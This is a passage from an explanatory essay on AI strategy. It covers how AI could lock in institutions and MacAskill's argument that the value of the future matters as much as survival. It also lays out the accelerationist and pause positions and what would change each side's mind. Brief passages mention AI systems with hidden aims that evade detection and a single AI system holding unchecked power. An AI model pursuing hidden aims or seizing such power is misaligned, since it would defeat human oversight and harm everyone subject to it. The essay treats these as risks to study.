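Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such lock-in would be technically possible, not that it will happen. It depends on developers learning to give AI precise and stable goals, which they can't yet do reliably. It also requires most of the world's military power to support the institution or be unable to resist it. Lock-in need not be bad, since people could use it to protect everyone's right to change all the other rules. But a ruler who expected to lose an election would have more reason to lock in their own rule instead.

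The risk of lock-in is a reason to distrust both speed and delay. The winner of a fast race might entrench itself before anyone could object, and so might the authority that enforced a long pause.

### Why survival might not be enough

In the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people concerned about the long-term future pay too much attention to whether humanity survives and too little to how good its future would be. The expected value of the future is roughly the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the value of the future if it does. If the chance of survival is 80% and the future would be 10% as good as it could be, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.1, while making the future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8.

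MacAskill thinks a very good future is a narrow target, because a single moral mistake could waste most of its value. For example, a rich and peaceful society might mistreat digital minds that turned out to have feelings, much as earlier societies accepted slavery. He doesn't expect everyone to converge on the right values. He sees some hope in bargains between groups that want different things, but these would work badly if a few people held all the power or if groups got their way through threats.

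This can reverse the case for delay. In the first example, waiting raised the chance of survival from 90% to 93%. If the future would be worth half of what is possible, waiting raises the expected value from 0.45 to about 0.47. But if the authority that enforces the delay becomes oppressive and lowers the value of the future from 50% to 45%, the expected value falls to about 0.42. If people use the delay to build fairer institutions and raise the value of the future to 60%, the expected value rises to about 0.56.

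It is harder to estimate how good a future would be than whether humanity will survive, and people with different values will give different estimates. The argument also depends on lock-in, because if later generations could easily fix our mistakes, it would make sense to focus on survival now and leave the rest to them.

### What would change people's minds

People who want to accelerate AI point out that waiting also has victims, since about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that AI might help cure. They also expect rivals to continue if their own country stops, and think researchers will learn more from advanced systems than from theory. Some, like Schmidt, doubt that governments will solve problems such as climate change without AI. Supporters of acceleration should reconsider if stronger systems turn out to have hidden aims that researchers are getting worse at finding.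 A verified pause that included China would also remove their argument about rivals.

Supporters of a pause think that nobody knows how to make superhuman AI safe, and that people may not get a second chance. Yudkowsky and Soares want countries to enforce a global ban. Ord, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, favours a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable agreement between the United States and China. Supporters should be less opposed to continuing if researchers had a reliable way to read an AI system's aims, tested on systems in which other researchers had hidden bad ones. They should also be less opposed if there were evidence that a major country was secretly advancing, because a pause would then give the lead to a government that breaks its promises.

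Strategists also disagree about how to win. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest allowing rapid automation so that angry workers demand a ban. They admit that this plan would hurt the workers it relies on, and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power and make international cooperation harder. If the public learned of the plan, workers might also turn against the people who had let them lose their jobs.

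Some strategists want to build coordination tools first. They believe that governments and companies would agree to much more if they could bargain quickly and check that others kept their word. Two rival governments could test this by using trusted inspectors on something less sensitive than advanced AI, then deciding whether to go further. If both accepted that the inspections worked but still refused to extend them, the obstacle would be conflicting interests, which better tools would do little to remove.

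Others care most about spreading power widely. They think a single company, government or AI system with unchecked power would be the worst outcome, even if it began with good intentions. They want many groups to have capable AI and distrust a global authority that could enforce a pause. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* raises a similar concern about Bostrom's suggestion that preventing catastrophic uses of technology may require strict political control.

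They should change their minds if AI makes it much easier to attack than to defend. If each of ten groups had a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 1% a year. With a thousand groups it would be 63%, unless better defences made each of them far less dangerous.
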